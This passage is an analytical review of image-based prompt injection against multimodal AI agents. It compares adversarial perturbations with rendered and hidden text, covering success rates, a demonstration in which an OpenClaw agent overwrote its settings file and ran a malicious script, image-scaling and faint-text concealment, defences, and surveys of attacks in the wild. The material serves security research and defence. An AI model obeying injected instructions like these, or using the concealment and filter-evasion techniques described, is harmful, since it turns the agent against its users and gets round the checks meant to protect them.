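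An outside attacker often doesn't know the user's question or which document it concerns. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving each refined line to another document with a different question, for the same victim model. Success fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini. They did not test an attacker who knows neither the model nor the question. If the two losses multiply, such an attacker would succeed roughly 13% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 26% on Gemini. Even 13% could be worthwhile for someone who can place the same image in front of many agents.

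In all these tests, the image arrived as part of the user's message. An agent that downloads an image itself may receive it as the result of a tool call, which developers train models to trust less. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to work less well in that case, but did not test it.

### Why CoTTA succeeded in one study and failed in the other

CoTTA had success rates of 53% and 58% on GPT-5 when Ding and colleagues tested it, but almost never worked when Chen and colleagues tested it under very different conditions.

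| | Ding and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, three open-weight models |
| User's request | A caption, or the answer to a science question | The answer to a question about a document |
| Attacker's goal | A short recommendation, or a fixed wrong answer | A private fact, or a full tool call |
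| Success | Similarity above 0.3 | The exact fact or call |
| OpenAI's newest model tested | 53% and 58% | 1% and 0% |
| Google's | 81% and 79% | 0% and 10% |
| Anthropic's | 7% and 2% | 0% and 0% |

For Claude, the studies hardly disagree, since CoTTA did badly on it in both. The conflict is over the OpenAI and Google models.

Looser scoring explains part of it. Most of the planted recommendations on GPT-5 were only approximate, as shown earlier, and would fail an exact-match test. But nearly all the successful wrong answers could have been exact matches, so most of that 58% would still count under stricter scoring.

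The user's request and the length of the target probably matter more. The model could give the stock wrong answer without abandoning the user's task. A tool call requires a function name and several arguments, is unrelated to a question about a document, and contradicts the tool's description. The private-data goal violates an explicit instruction in the system prompt.

Drawn text also did worse in this setting, which suggests that the task was harder for any attack. The plain descriptions succeeded at most 18% of the time on the commercial models, whereas similar instructions had worked up to about half the time on the screenshot-based agents that Cao and colleagues tested.

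Newer models may resist CoTTA better, but they are still vulnerable to some perturbations. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy got GPT-5.5 to misdescribe pictures, as did Nie and colleagues. So CoTTA probably failed on GPT-5.5 more because of the goal than because of the model. Running CoTTA's original short targets on the newer models would test this directly, but neither group did so.

Image resolution is another possible cause. CoTTA works at the low, fixed resolution that CLIP accepts, which suits photographs better than pages of small print. TransferEns could handle larger images and also failed, so resolution can't fully explain why the perturbations failed. Low resolution may still have hurt CoTTA, which depends partly on the model detecting faint writing.

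### A test on a live agent

Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can take part in a public channel on the chat service Discord. The attacker, a stranger in the channel, sends the assistant a message and an image to make it overwrite one of its own settings files. OpenClaw loads this file into the system prompt whenever it starts, so a sentence added there stays in force until somebody removes it, and it can authorise something the owner never approved.

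OpenClaw marks messages from strangers as untrusted and warns the model not to follow instructions in them. The researchers first ran 100 cases in a simulation of this setup. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model made the exact call and posted nothing else that might alert people in the channel.

| Model | Message alone | Message and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

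The message alone failed on GPT-5.5 even after a long automated search for better wording. The researchers then sent one of the successful images, with its message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent overwrote the file, and after a follow-up message it downloaded and ran a malicious script. The test used an isolated container and invented data.

This is strong evidence that an image can contribute to real damage, because the harm went well beyond the wording of a reply. It is less useful for comparing the two attacks, because the researchers tried no perturbations here and didn't report how the image did without its message. The attack was also easier in one respect than the one on the scanned advertisement, since the stranger talked to the agent directly and his image didn't have to compete with an honest user's question. The success rates come only from the simulation,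 because the live test was a single demonstration.

### Where perturbations might still win

Chen and colleagues built both the winning attack and TransferEns, and ran the other attacks themselves. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than its rivals, and the same concern applies to Li and colleagues and to Zhu. Tuning alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 0% and 47%, but a specialist in perturbations might have got a result above zero. The comparison also lacks the stronger transfer methods of 2026, such as averaging gradients over several crops. However, those methods were designed to change descriptions and tend to lose exact detail, so they would probably do poorly at producing a tool call too.

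A larger omission is that Chen and colleagues tested only transfer, not white-box attacks. Three of the six victims have public weights, so a real attacker could have computed the perturbation on the victim itself. Bailey and colleagues succeeded with an email command on LLaVA, which suggests that a direct attack on the open-weight victims would have a success rate well above zero. But the refined text already produced exact tool calls on those three models 85% to 100% of the time. Even a near-perfect perturbation would barely improve on that, so the main reason to use one would be to hide the attack.

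The result might also change when the attacker's goal is to make a model misdescribe a picture. Zhu's test comes closest to testing this, but its perturbations were weak, and none of the three studies compares rendered text with the best current methods for causing misdescriptions.

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) shows that a false description can do lasting harm without any command when an assistant remembers earlier conversations. Such an assistant stores the pictures a user shares and retrieves them when they seem relevant to a later question. The attacker alters one of those pictures so that the assistant misremembers what it showed. In one example, an assistant could remember a meal as free of an allergen it contained.

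Bouzidi and colleagues built the perturbations on three public CLIP encoders, without access to the systems they attacked. They tested five memory systems and succeeded 61.6% of the time when earlier conversation had established what the picture showed, and 58.4% when the topic was new. An attempt counted as a success if the assistant retrieved the altered picture and gave an answer close enough to the attacker's target, so the exact wording didn't matter. The attacker needs a way to alter the user's own pictures, for example by compromising the service that hosts them, which is much harder than sending someone a scan. If an attacker has that access and only needs to plant a false belief, it matters little that perturbations fail to produce tool calls.

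## Which attack is harder to notice, for people and for filters?

An attacker who wants an exact command followed but lacks the target's weights would choose a perturbation over written text mainly because people and filters may miss it. The evidence that they miss it is weaker than the word "imperceptible" suggests. Researchers usually call a perturbation imperceptible because it stays within a pixel budget or scores well on an image-quality formula, and seldom because viewers failed to see it.

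### How papers measure visibility

The usual formula is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

Here r is the root-mean-square change in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by 16 gives about 24 decibels, and smaller changes give higher scores. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 30.2 decibels for their transfer attack, or a typical change of about 8 levels. *Seeing No Evil* (2026), which attacks the open model LLaVA, reports 28.2 decibels, or about 10 levels, and calls its images visually indistinguishable from the originals at 16/255. It also reports a structural similarity score of 0.990, where 1 means identical. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to assess what it calls human imperceptibility, and Liu and Lao measure stealth by PSNR and pixel budget.

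We can't tell from these numbers whether anyone would see the change. Brightening a whole photograph by 8 levels gives the same PSNR as adding a speckled pattern that moves each value up or down by 8. A viewer who has never seen the original would probably miss the first, but might well notice the second. An average can also hide strong local changes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack allows the full budget only in the parts of the picture that most affect the model's answer. In the one perturbation they analyse closely, on a photograph of a butterfly, the changes cluster around 15 levels. Their three annotators judged the models' replies, not the pictures.

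Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, argue that automated measures predict human perception poorly, and propose a definition based on viewers instead. People rate how modified an image looks. If R(x) is the rating of an original image and R(x′) the rating of an altered one, the alteration is imperceptible when

| E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)] | ≤ Δ

where E is the average over viewers and images, and Δ is a small tolerance, which they set at 0.2. They applied this test with 346 participants to six attacks that have no pixel budget. Three of the attacks shift colours and three redraw parts of the picture with an image generator, and all are supposed to look natural. None passed. This doesn't show that a perturbation within 8/255 would fail too, but it is a good reason not to accept a claim of invisibility that nobody has tested on viewers.

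### What viewers noticed

No published study appears to have tested whether people notice the perturbations that fool current commercial models. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on other kinds of vision model.

For *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of images, each showing an original beside its altered version. They rated a pair 1 if the images looked the same, 2 if they saw a difference that wasn't annoying, and 3 if the difference was annoying. The average stayed below 2 at budgets up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. An average above 2.5 requires more than half the ratings to be 3s, so viewers mostly saw an annoying difference at 16/255, the budget behind most of the transfer results in this report. The change may still have been visible at 8/255, because an average below 2 can include many 2s.

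That test made the changes easier to spot by showing the original alongside, whereas the user with the scanned advertisement has only the altered copy. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people correctly identified perturbed images at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. People almost always missed the weakest changes but caught those at 4/255 and 8/255 fairly regularly. These perturbations targeted image classifiers, and ones made for a vision-language model may look different.

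How visible a perturbation is also depends on the image. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) suggests that a perturbation of 16/255 is large enough to affect what people see. In its example, the attack wiped out the kerbs beside a bobsled and left faint shapes on the white background. The model had been trained to resist attacks, which probably makes the changes more conspicuous. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) similarly reports visible artefacts when an attack has to work reliably on a robust network. Most transfer studies perturb photographs, where grass or fur can mask some of the noise. Noise may be harder to hide on a scanned page, which may be largely blank paper.

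A smaller perturbation budget makes the attack much harder against a closed model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested three budgets with the version of their attack that queries the target, aiming only to change its description of the image.

| Budget | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

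Viewers in the pose-estimation study saw annoying differences at the same perturbation budget that works on all three models. An attacker with the model's weights can often succeed with a smaller budget.

A visible perturbation is harder to recognize as an attack than visible text. Someone who notices grain in a scan will probably blame the scanner or the file's compression, whereas anyone who notices a written instruction to delete a repository can read it.

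### Writing that people miss

Attackers can hide text too, as security researchers have shown on real products. Perplexity's Comet browser lets a user take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe how Chaikin placed instructions in an image on a page, in a colour so close to the background that a person would hardly see them. When the user took a screenshot, the assistant read the instructions, failed to separate them from the user's question, and used its browser tools as the attacker wanted.

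Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. They give no success rate. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. Their timeline includes no reply or fix from Perplexity.

The image-scaling attack that Trail of Bits published in August 2025 hides text more thoroughly, because the words aren't legible in the file the user opens. When software shrinks an image, it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of a group of old ones. The researchers altered the pixels with the most weight, so that letters appeared in the small version while the large one still looked harmless. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent product.

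In the command-line demonstration, a user uploaded such a picture and the model emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image. It ran every action without user confirmation because the researchers had used a connector's default settings, which approve tool calls automatically. Vertex AI Studio showed a preview, but of the large, harmless version.

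SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out that image scaling attacks aren't new. Earlier versions targeted computer-vision systems that required images of a fixed size. The technique is hard to classify as either a perturbation or rendered text, because the attacker computes pixel changes but the shrunken image the model receives contains ordinary writing. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, only knowledge of the shrinking method, which Trail of Bits had to identify separately for each product.

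Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users exactly what the model receives. Its write-up mentions no response from Google or Genspark. Some newer models are less exposed to the attack because they accept larger images at full size, and the hidden letters appear only when the image is shrunk.

### What hiding the text costs

Chen and colleagues measured how the attack's success rate changes as an injected line gets fainter. They placed the line on a strip at the top of the scan and changed the strip's colour in steps from black to nearly the colour of the page. The table shows how often each model made the exact tool call.

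| Contrast | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| Third | 30% | 26% | 82% |
| Fourth | 13% | 0% | 82% |
| Fifth | 7% | 0% | 82% |
| Lowest | 0% | 0% | 77% |

On GPT-5.5 and Claude, the attacker has to choose between a line that people can easily see and a faint one that seldom or never works. On Gemini, the faint line works almost as well as the visible one. The table doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 and Claude fail to read the faint line or read it and ignore it. If they can't read it, later models with better vision could lose this protection. The researchers varied one feature of the text at a time, so an attacker who searched for wording that works in faint text might do better than these figures suggest.

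Making the writing small or moving it to the side also usually lowers the attack's success rate. With letters 8 pixels high, the rate was 5% on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude, compared with 47% on both when the sentence filled one line across the page. On Gemini it ranged from 65% to 88% across all sizes, with no clear trend. When the line moved from the top to the left or right of the page, the rate fell to 14% or less on GPT-5.5, 7% or less on Claude, and 36% to 45% on Gemini. The position that works best is also one where a person opening the scan is likely to look first.

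Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, found the same trade-off on photographs with an older model, GPT-4-turbo. They tried to make the model output a fixed string. With bright purple letters, shrunk only when necessary, the best two of their twelve wordings succeeded every time and the worst succeeded 73% of the time. They then retested the eight wordings that had succeeded at least 90% of the time, using much smaller letters in the same bright purple. Average success was 38% at the largest of these smaller sizes and zero at the smallest.

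Using colour to hide the letters lowered the success rate further. Their program looked for a large, even area of the photograph, such as pavement or water, and drew the letters in a shade slightly different from that area's average colour. This was the most successful of their hidden versions, working 64% of the time. When they used the average colour itself, success fell to 18%. A third version, which blended each letter into the photograph pixel by pixel, hid the writing better but never succeeded more than 10% of the time.

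The 64% figure makes the attack look stronger than the evidence shows, for two reasons. The researchers sent each photograph without a user's question, so the hidden instruction was the only request. They also call the writing nearly invisible but report no test on viewers, so, as with perturbations, it is unknown whether people would notice it.

Giving faint text and perturbations the same pixel budget, as Zhu does, doesn't show which is harder to notice. People recognise the edges and straight strokes of letters even at low contrast, whereas noise of the same strength has no shape to pick out. Nobody seems to have asked viewers to compare the two.

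### What a text filter can read

Filters are in principle well suited to detecting written injections, because they can check any text that OCR extracts from an image. In the Comet attack, the hidden words reached the assistant through some form of text recognition, so a filter at that point could have checked words that the user couldn't see.

A perturbation contains no text for the filter to read, only many small changes to the image. Mixed attacks such as CoTTA fall in between, because they add faint text that a sensitive OCR system might detect.

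The filter also has to read text at least as well as the model it protects. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed instructions written at a contrast where GPT-5.5 never did. If a developer guarded Gemini with an OCR system that misses such faint text, the injection would pass the check and still work. OCR must also run on the image after it is shrunk. The letters in Trail of Bits' pictures appear only after shrinking, so OCR on the original upload would find no instruction.

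Reading the injected text doesn't guarantee recognising it as an attack. Chen and colleagues' injections often look like a formatting request or a note about processing the document. A filter that searches for explicit instructions to ignore the user could easily miss them.

To detect perturbations, a developer might instead ask a vision model whether an image looks altered. Fazlija and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which consistently flagged altered images from four of their six attacks. But those attacks change colours and objects, and the study doesn't cover noise within a small perturbation budget.

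### Compression, resizing and smoothing

Ordinary image processing can damage a perturbation even if nobody suspects one. JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, which measure patterns from broad shading to fine speckle. It then rounds each coefficient c to a multiple of a step size q:

c′ = q · round(c / q)

Any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, so in a smooth part of the picture a faint speckle tends to disappear while broad shading survives. Shrinking has a similar effect. If four neighbouring values change by +8, −8, +8 and −8, their average stays the same, but if all four change by +8, the average also rises by 8.

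The damage therefore depends on how fine the perturbation is. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) attacked LLaVA with white-box perturbations of 2/255. The attack cut the model's accuracy on one image-recognition test from 62.5% to 25%, and JPEG compression brought it back to 51%. On questions about photographs, accuracy fell from 86% to 45% and recovered to 68%. Compression undid more than half the harm in both tests, but the perturbation was very small and the attacker hadn't designed it to survive compression.

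Larger perturbations designed to transfer between models are much more robust to image processing. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy processed 50 of their altered images in several ways before showing them to GPT-4o and GPT-5. The table shows the attack success rates at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Processing | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
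| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Added random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

With 50 pictures, differences of a few percentage points mean little, so compression and resizing had no clear effect. Smoothing and noise reduced success, but more than half the attacks still worked. The resizing test only enlarged the pictures, from 224 pixels square to 512 and 768, and enlarging loses much less information than shrinking. The result is therefore weak evidence about a large scan that a product has to shrink to fit the model.

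These attacks also aimed to make the model describe a target picture. Smoothing seems to remove detail before it removes the general subject. On GPT-5, the share of replies that contained all three keywords for the target picture fell from 24% to between 6% and 10% with noise or smoothing. GPT-4o showed no such drop, but its share was only 8% to begin with. A perturbation that has to convey an exact command would probably be weakened more than one that only has to suggest a dog, though this test didn't include any commands.

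Xu and colleagues propose a defence that works without altering the image. It rephrases the user's question, splits it into simpler ones and combines the answers, on the theory that a perturbation won't corrupt all of them in the same way. This raised LLaVA's accuracy under attack to 57% on image recognition and 75% on questions about photographs, and adding JPEG compression raised it to 61% and 77%. When the researchers redesigned the perturbation to work across many rephrasings, accuracy without compression fell only slightly, to 53% and 70% at worst. The full version takes 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5. The method is meant for questions with a correct answer, and the study doesn't show whether it would stop an agent from issuing a command.

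### Measures against written injections

Chen and colleagues tested seven defences on the images their text attack had produced for the three commercial models. The table shows how often the model still made the attacker's exact tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
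| Prompt: use tools only if the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then restore it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Add OCR text with injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Add all OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No single defence brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models, though each model had a different defence that cut it to 5% or less. Blurring the image by halving its resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still worked more than half the time on Gemini. The most consistent defence was to give the model all the text that OCR had found, with a warning before and after that text not to follow any instructions in it.

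Adding a warning to the filtered text lowered attack success from 19% to 3% on Claude and from 46% to 16% on Gemini, though it made little difference on GPT-5.5. The warning may have worked better than removing the injections because none of the OCR defences blocked anything. The model received the original image along with the extracted text, so an instruction deleted from the text was still in the picture, and telling the model not to trust it seems to have helped.

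A stricter system could refuse any image in which OCR finds an instruction, or pass on only the cleaned text and withhold the picture. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest something similar, replacing the image with a safe written description. Replacing the image with text would stop written injections and perturbations from reaching the main model directly, provided the filter catches the injected words. A perturbation could still mislead whichever model writes the description. The user would also lose whatever the text leaves out, which matters much more for a photograph than for a receipt. Chen and colleagues didn't test either design.

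The percentages could understate the success rate of an attacker who knows about the defence. The researchers refined every injection on a model without defences and added the defence afterwards, but an attacker could run the same search with the defence switched on. That search raised success on the undefended Claude from 6% to 47%, so a determined attacker might also raise a residual rate of 6%. On the other hand, the researchers tested each measure separately, and a product could combine several.

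JPEG compression roughly halved the success of Chen and colleagues' written injections on GPT-5.5 and Claude, but barely affected Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's perturbations. These results complicate the usual view that processing destroys perturbations and spares text. The two tests aren't comparable, because Chen and colleagues compressed much more heavily and required an exact tool call. But a developer shouldn't assume that routine compression will stop perturbations at 16/255.

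### When hiding the attack matters

Concealment matters most when a person looks at the image before the agent acts on it. If the user opens the scanned advertisement and sees a line about deleting a repository, the attack probably ends there. Hidden text might get past the user and work on Gemini, but it would rarely work on GPT-5.5 or Claude. A perturbation might get past the user too, but it has to produce the exact command, which transferred perturbations almost never did in Chen and colleagues' tests. The stranger wants an image that looks clean and delivers a precise command to a closed model, and that combination is therefore the hardest to achieve with either method.

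Many images are never checked by a person. In Ghostcommit, plainly visible text was enough because reviewers rarely opened the image. An agent that collects images from web pages or a shared inbox may act on one before anyone has seen it. In these cases, an attacker gains little by hiding the instructions from people with faint text or a perturbation, and can use the large, clear letters that work best. If a filter checks the image, a perturbation has a real advantage, provided it can achieve the attacker's goal at all.

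When an agent works unattended, its actions are more likely to reveal the attack than the image is. A deleted repository looks the same in the logs whether rendered text or a perturbation caused the deletion. The attacker may also be able to remove some of the evidence, and Chen and colleagues note that in the OpenClaw attack he could delete his messages afterwards. An investigator who recovers the image would find rendered text easier to identify because the action is written out, while a perturbed scan may look no different from the other files the agent opened that day.

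This is why Trail of Bits regards user confirmation as a stronger defence than any change to image processing. If the agent must ask before a sensitive tool call, a user who asked about an advertisement will see a request to delete a repository, however well the attacker hid the instruction. This works only if the user reads the request. It also covers only actions, so if a perturbation makes the model misreport what a picture shows, the user has nothing to confirm.

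## Has either attack been used by real attackers?

Researchers carried out every attack described so far. They tested some in the laboratory, as when Chen and colleagues measured success rates on prepared scans. They demonstrated others, such as Ghostcommit and the faint text that hijacked Perplexity's browser, on working products. These results don't show that anyone has used an image to attack a real victim. Evidence of that has to come from surveys of live web pages and emails, or from investigations of real incidents.

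Security companies don't always distinguish demonstrations from crimes. Darktrace's *How email delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI* explains ShadowLeak, a ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI has since fixed, by describing criminals who email a hidden prompt to a target. But researchers at Radware, another security company, found the flaw and demonstrated it.

Excluding the demonstrations, almost all recorded attacks used text in web pages and emails. There is no confirmed case of real attackers using perturbations or, with one partial exception, text drawn into images.

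### Injections on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the fullest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles. After checking, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

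| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Keeping personal data or copyrighted work out of AI systems | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Only the last two rows clearly involve a commercial or criminal motive, though some of the copyright notices presumably protect a business. In 78% of cases, the site's own operator planted the injection, rather than an outsider posting on the site. Many of these operators seem to be trying to fend off the programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

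The injections rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues tested them. They asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages containing injections, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), and the commercial models did so in 5 of their 800. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. However, summarising is an easy task to defend, and the models had no tools to misuse.

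Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each one belonged to the page's subject, and had people check the results. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase may be from a very small number. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

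Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at data from its own web monitoring. Its March 2026 report includes pages designed to make an AI agent buy running shoes, make a donation, or send $5,000 to someone's payment account. It also breaks down how attackers placed the instructions on the page.

| Placement of the instruction | Share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary visible text | 37.8% |
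| Attributes in the page's code | 19.8% |
| Text that the page's styling stops the browser from displaying | 16.9% |
| Text shrunk to nothing | 6.5% |
| Text in the background colour | 4.9% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 3.5% |
| Other | 10.6% |

None of the named categories involves a picture, though Unit 42 doesn't say what the last row contains.

Smaller reports add examples of the same kind. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections on live sites, which the company found by searching for four trigger phrases. The attackers' aims included financial fraud and the theft of access keys. The reports overlap, so adding up their cases would count some twice. For example, the running-shoe site in Unit 42's report is also on a list of related sites in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026.

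### Scams, phishing and tools for sale

Zscaler, another security company, describes two campaigns with a clear criminal motive. In one, the attacker built fake documentation for a Python library and made it rank well in search results. The attacker hid text on the page telling coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The attacker also asked human visitors to pay, so the scheme didn't depend on agents.

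We don't know whether any victim's agent has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asks for, and Zscaler thinks the payments may come from earlier attacks. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models made the payment when given a payment tool with no spending limit. The test shows only that the page can fool an agent set up this way, though Zscaler calls the result measurable real-world impact.

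The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to treat the fake site as the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when given it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given the site alone. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one.

Criminals have tried hiding instructions for AI assistants in emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research that the security company Barracuda published in October. Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign in which each email had a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for their AI assistant. If the recipient ignored the email, the assistant might still present it as urgent in a summary of the inbox. Barracuda also describes an invoice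 with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false request to change a supplier's payment details. The four hiding methods Barracuda saw most often all conceal text in an email's code. It did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Hidden text in a phishing email isn't always an injection. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) covers more than a million fake retail emails with hidden text meant to get past spam filters. According to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, the company Sublime Security has seen attackers pad emails with dull hidden text that contains no commands but is meant to make AI filters judge the emails harmless.

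An attacker's purpose can be unclear even when investigators can read the hidden text. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes an analyst who found hidden text in a phishing email that closely resembled an AI prompt. The analyst suspected it was meant to confuse the AI tools security teams use to sort suspicious emails, but could not rule out random filler or a false trail.

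In July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint published *Notes from Underground*, the source of reports that August that criminals were building injection tools. Proofpoint's researchers found sellers on closed criminal forums offering programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Prices start at about $150 a month. The calendar tool is perhaps the most worrying, because an invitation can enter the victim's calendar without being accepted, and an assistant may then read it unprompted.

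Proofpoint calls these tools experimental and doubts that agents will process some of the hidden text. It also says that few attackers have shifted their daily work to AI systems, and speculates that they have little reason to while deceiving people still works. A forum advertisement shows that someone hopes to sell a tool, which is weaker evidence of real attacks than a victim or even a live malicious page.

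### The one page that drew its text

The closest case to an image attack in these reports is a scam advertisement that Unit 42 found in December 2025. The page sold military-style sunglasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the advertisement. In one, a script drew the instruction onto a canvas, an area of a web page that holds pixels instead of characters. Unit 42 notes that some programs that read web pages would recover the words through OCR.

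This case counts as rendered text, and the attacker had an obvious criminal motive. But it is a weak precedent, because the canvas was a minor part of an attack that otherwise relied on text in the page's code, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad reviewer. No other public report up to early December 2026 appears to document criminal or commercial use of an injection drawn into an image, or of a perturbation aimed at an AI assistant.

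Images appear elsewhere in the surveys, but only as containers for ordinary text, which a model would read without processing any pixels. Another of the 24 attempts on the sunglasses page stored its instruction as characters inside the code of an image file. Khodayari and colleagues found one injection in an image tag, which must have been in the tag's code and not in the picture, because they searched only text. One of the malicious advertisements that Proofpoint saw put its instruction in an image's alt text, the written description a web page provides for people who can't see the picture.

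Page text and image text are less distinct than this count suggests, because an agent that works from screenshots receives the page as pixels. The 37.8% of Unit 42's injections that were plainly visible would reach such an agent as rendered text, even though the attacker wrote them as ordinary page text. Most of the hidden ones wouldn't reach it, since a screenshot leaves out the page's code and anything off the screen. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed that a person could see the instruction in only 236 of their 15,387 cases. Attackers therefore seem to write mainly for systems that read a page's code, and would have to change their methods to reach agents that rely on screenshots.

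### What the missing reports show

The lack of reports doesn't show that nobody uses perturbations, because a search for suspicious phrases can't find them, or even legible instructions in a photograph. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their count as a lower bound for explicit text. They and Google both relied on Common Crawl, which omits most social media, where people post many pictures. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

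That leaves reports from victims and investigators. Suppose that attackers have carried out n attacks, and that each independently has a probability q of somebody recognising it and publishing the fact. The chance of seeing no report is then

P(no report) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of recognising each attack | 10 attacks | 50 attacks | 300 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
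| 20% | 11% | 0.001% | Almost 0% |

If there had been 50 attacks, each with a 1% chance of being recognized, probably none would have been recognized. With a 20% chance each, the probability that all 50 went unrecognized would be about 1 in 70,000. If no attacks have been recognized, someone who initially thought 50 attacks and no attacks equally likely should lower the probability of 50 attacks only to 38% if the chance of recognition was 1%, but almost to zero if it was 20%.

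For a perturbation, q is probably low because a report requires several steps. The victim has to notice that something went wrong, still have the image, and get somebody to test it, and the tester then has to publish the result. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%, q would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. These figures are guesses, but they show how a few ordinary steps can make a report unlikely. If the attack produces a false description, noticing it may be the hardest step, since people are used to models making mistakes.

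The testing step is much easier for rendered text because anyone who opens the image can read the instruction. If 80% of victims who still had the image recognised the attack, q would be 4%, and the chance of no report after 50 attacks would fall from 61% to 13%. The lack of reports is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against the use of rendered text than of perturbations, even though rendered text is much easier to make.

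The formula assumes that investigators discover each attack independently of the others, which may be wrong. If the 50 attacks came from five campaigns, and investigators either recognised a whole campaign or missed it, a 20% chance of recognising each campaign would leave a 33% chance of finding none (0.8⁵). On the other hand, one discovery could lead investigators to search for similar images and find many more.

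The lack of reports is decent evidence against hundreds of independent perturbation attacks, unless far fewer than 1% of attacks are recognized, but poor evidence against a few dozen. A better reason to doubt that criminals are using perturbations to issue commands is that transferred perturbations almost never produced an exact command in tests. That reason doesn't apply to perturbations that make a model describe an image falsely. Someone who gets a forbidden picture past a moderation model this way has no reason to tell anyone, and the platform may never look at the picture again.

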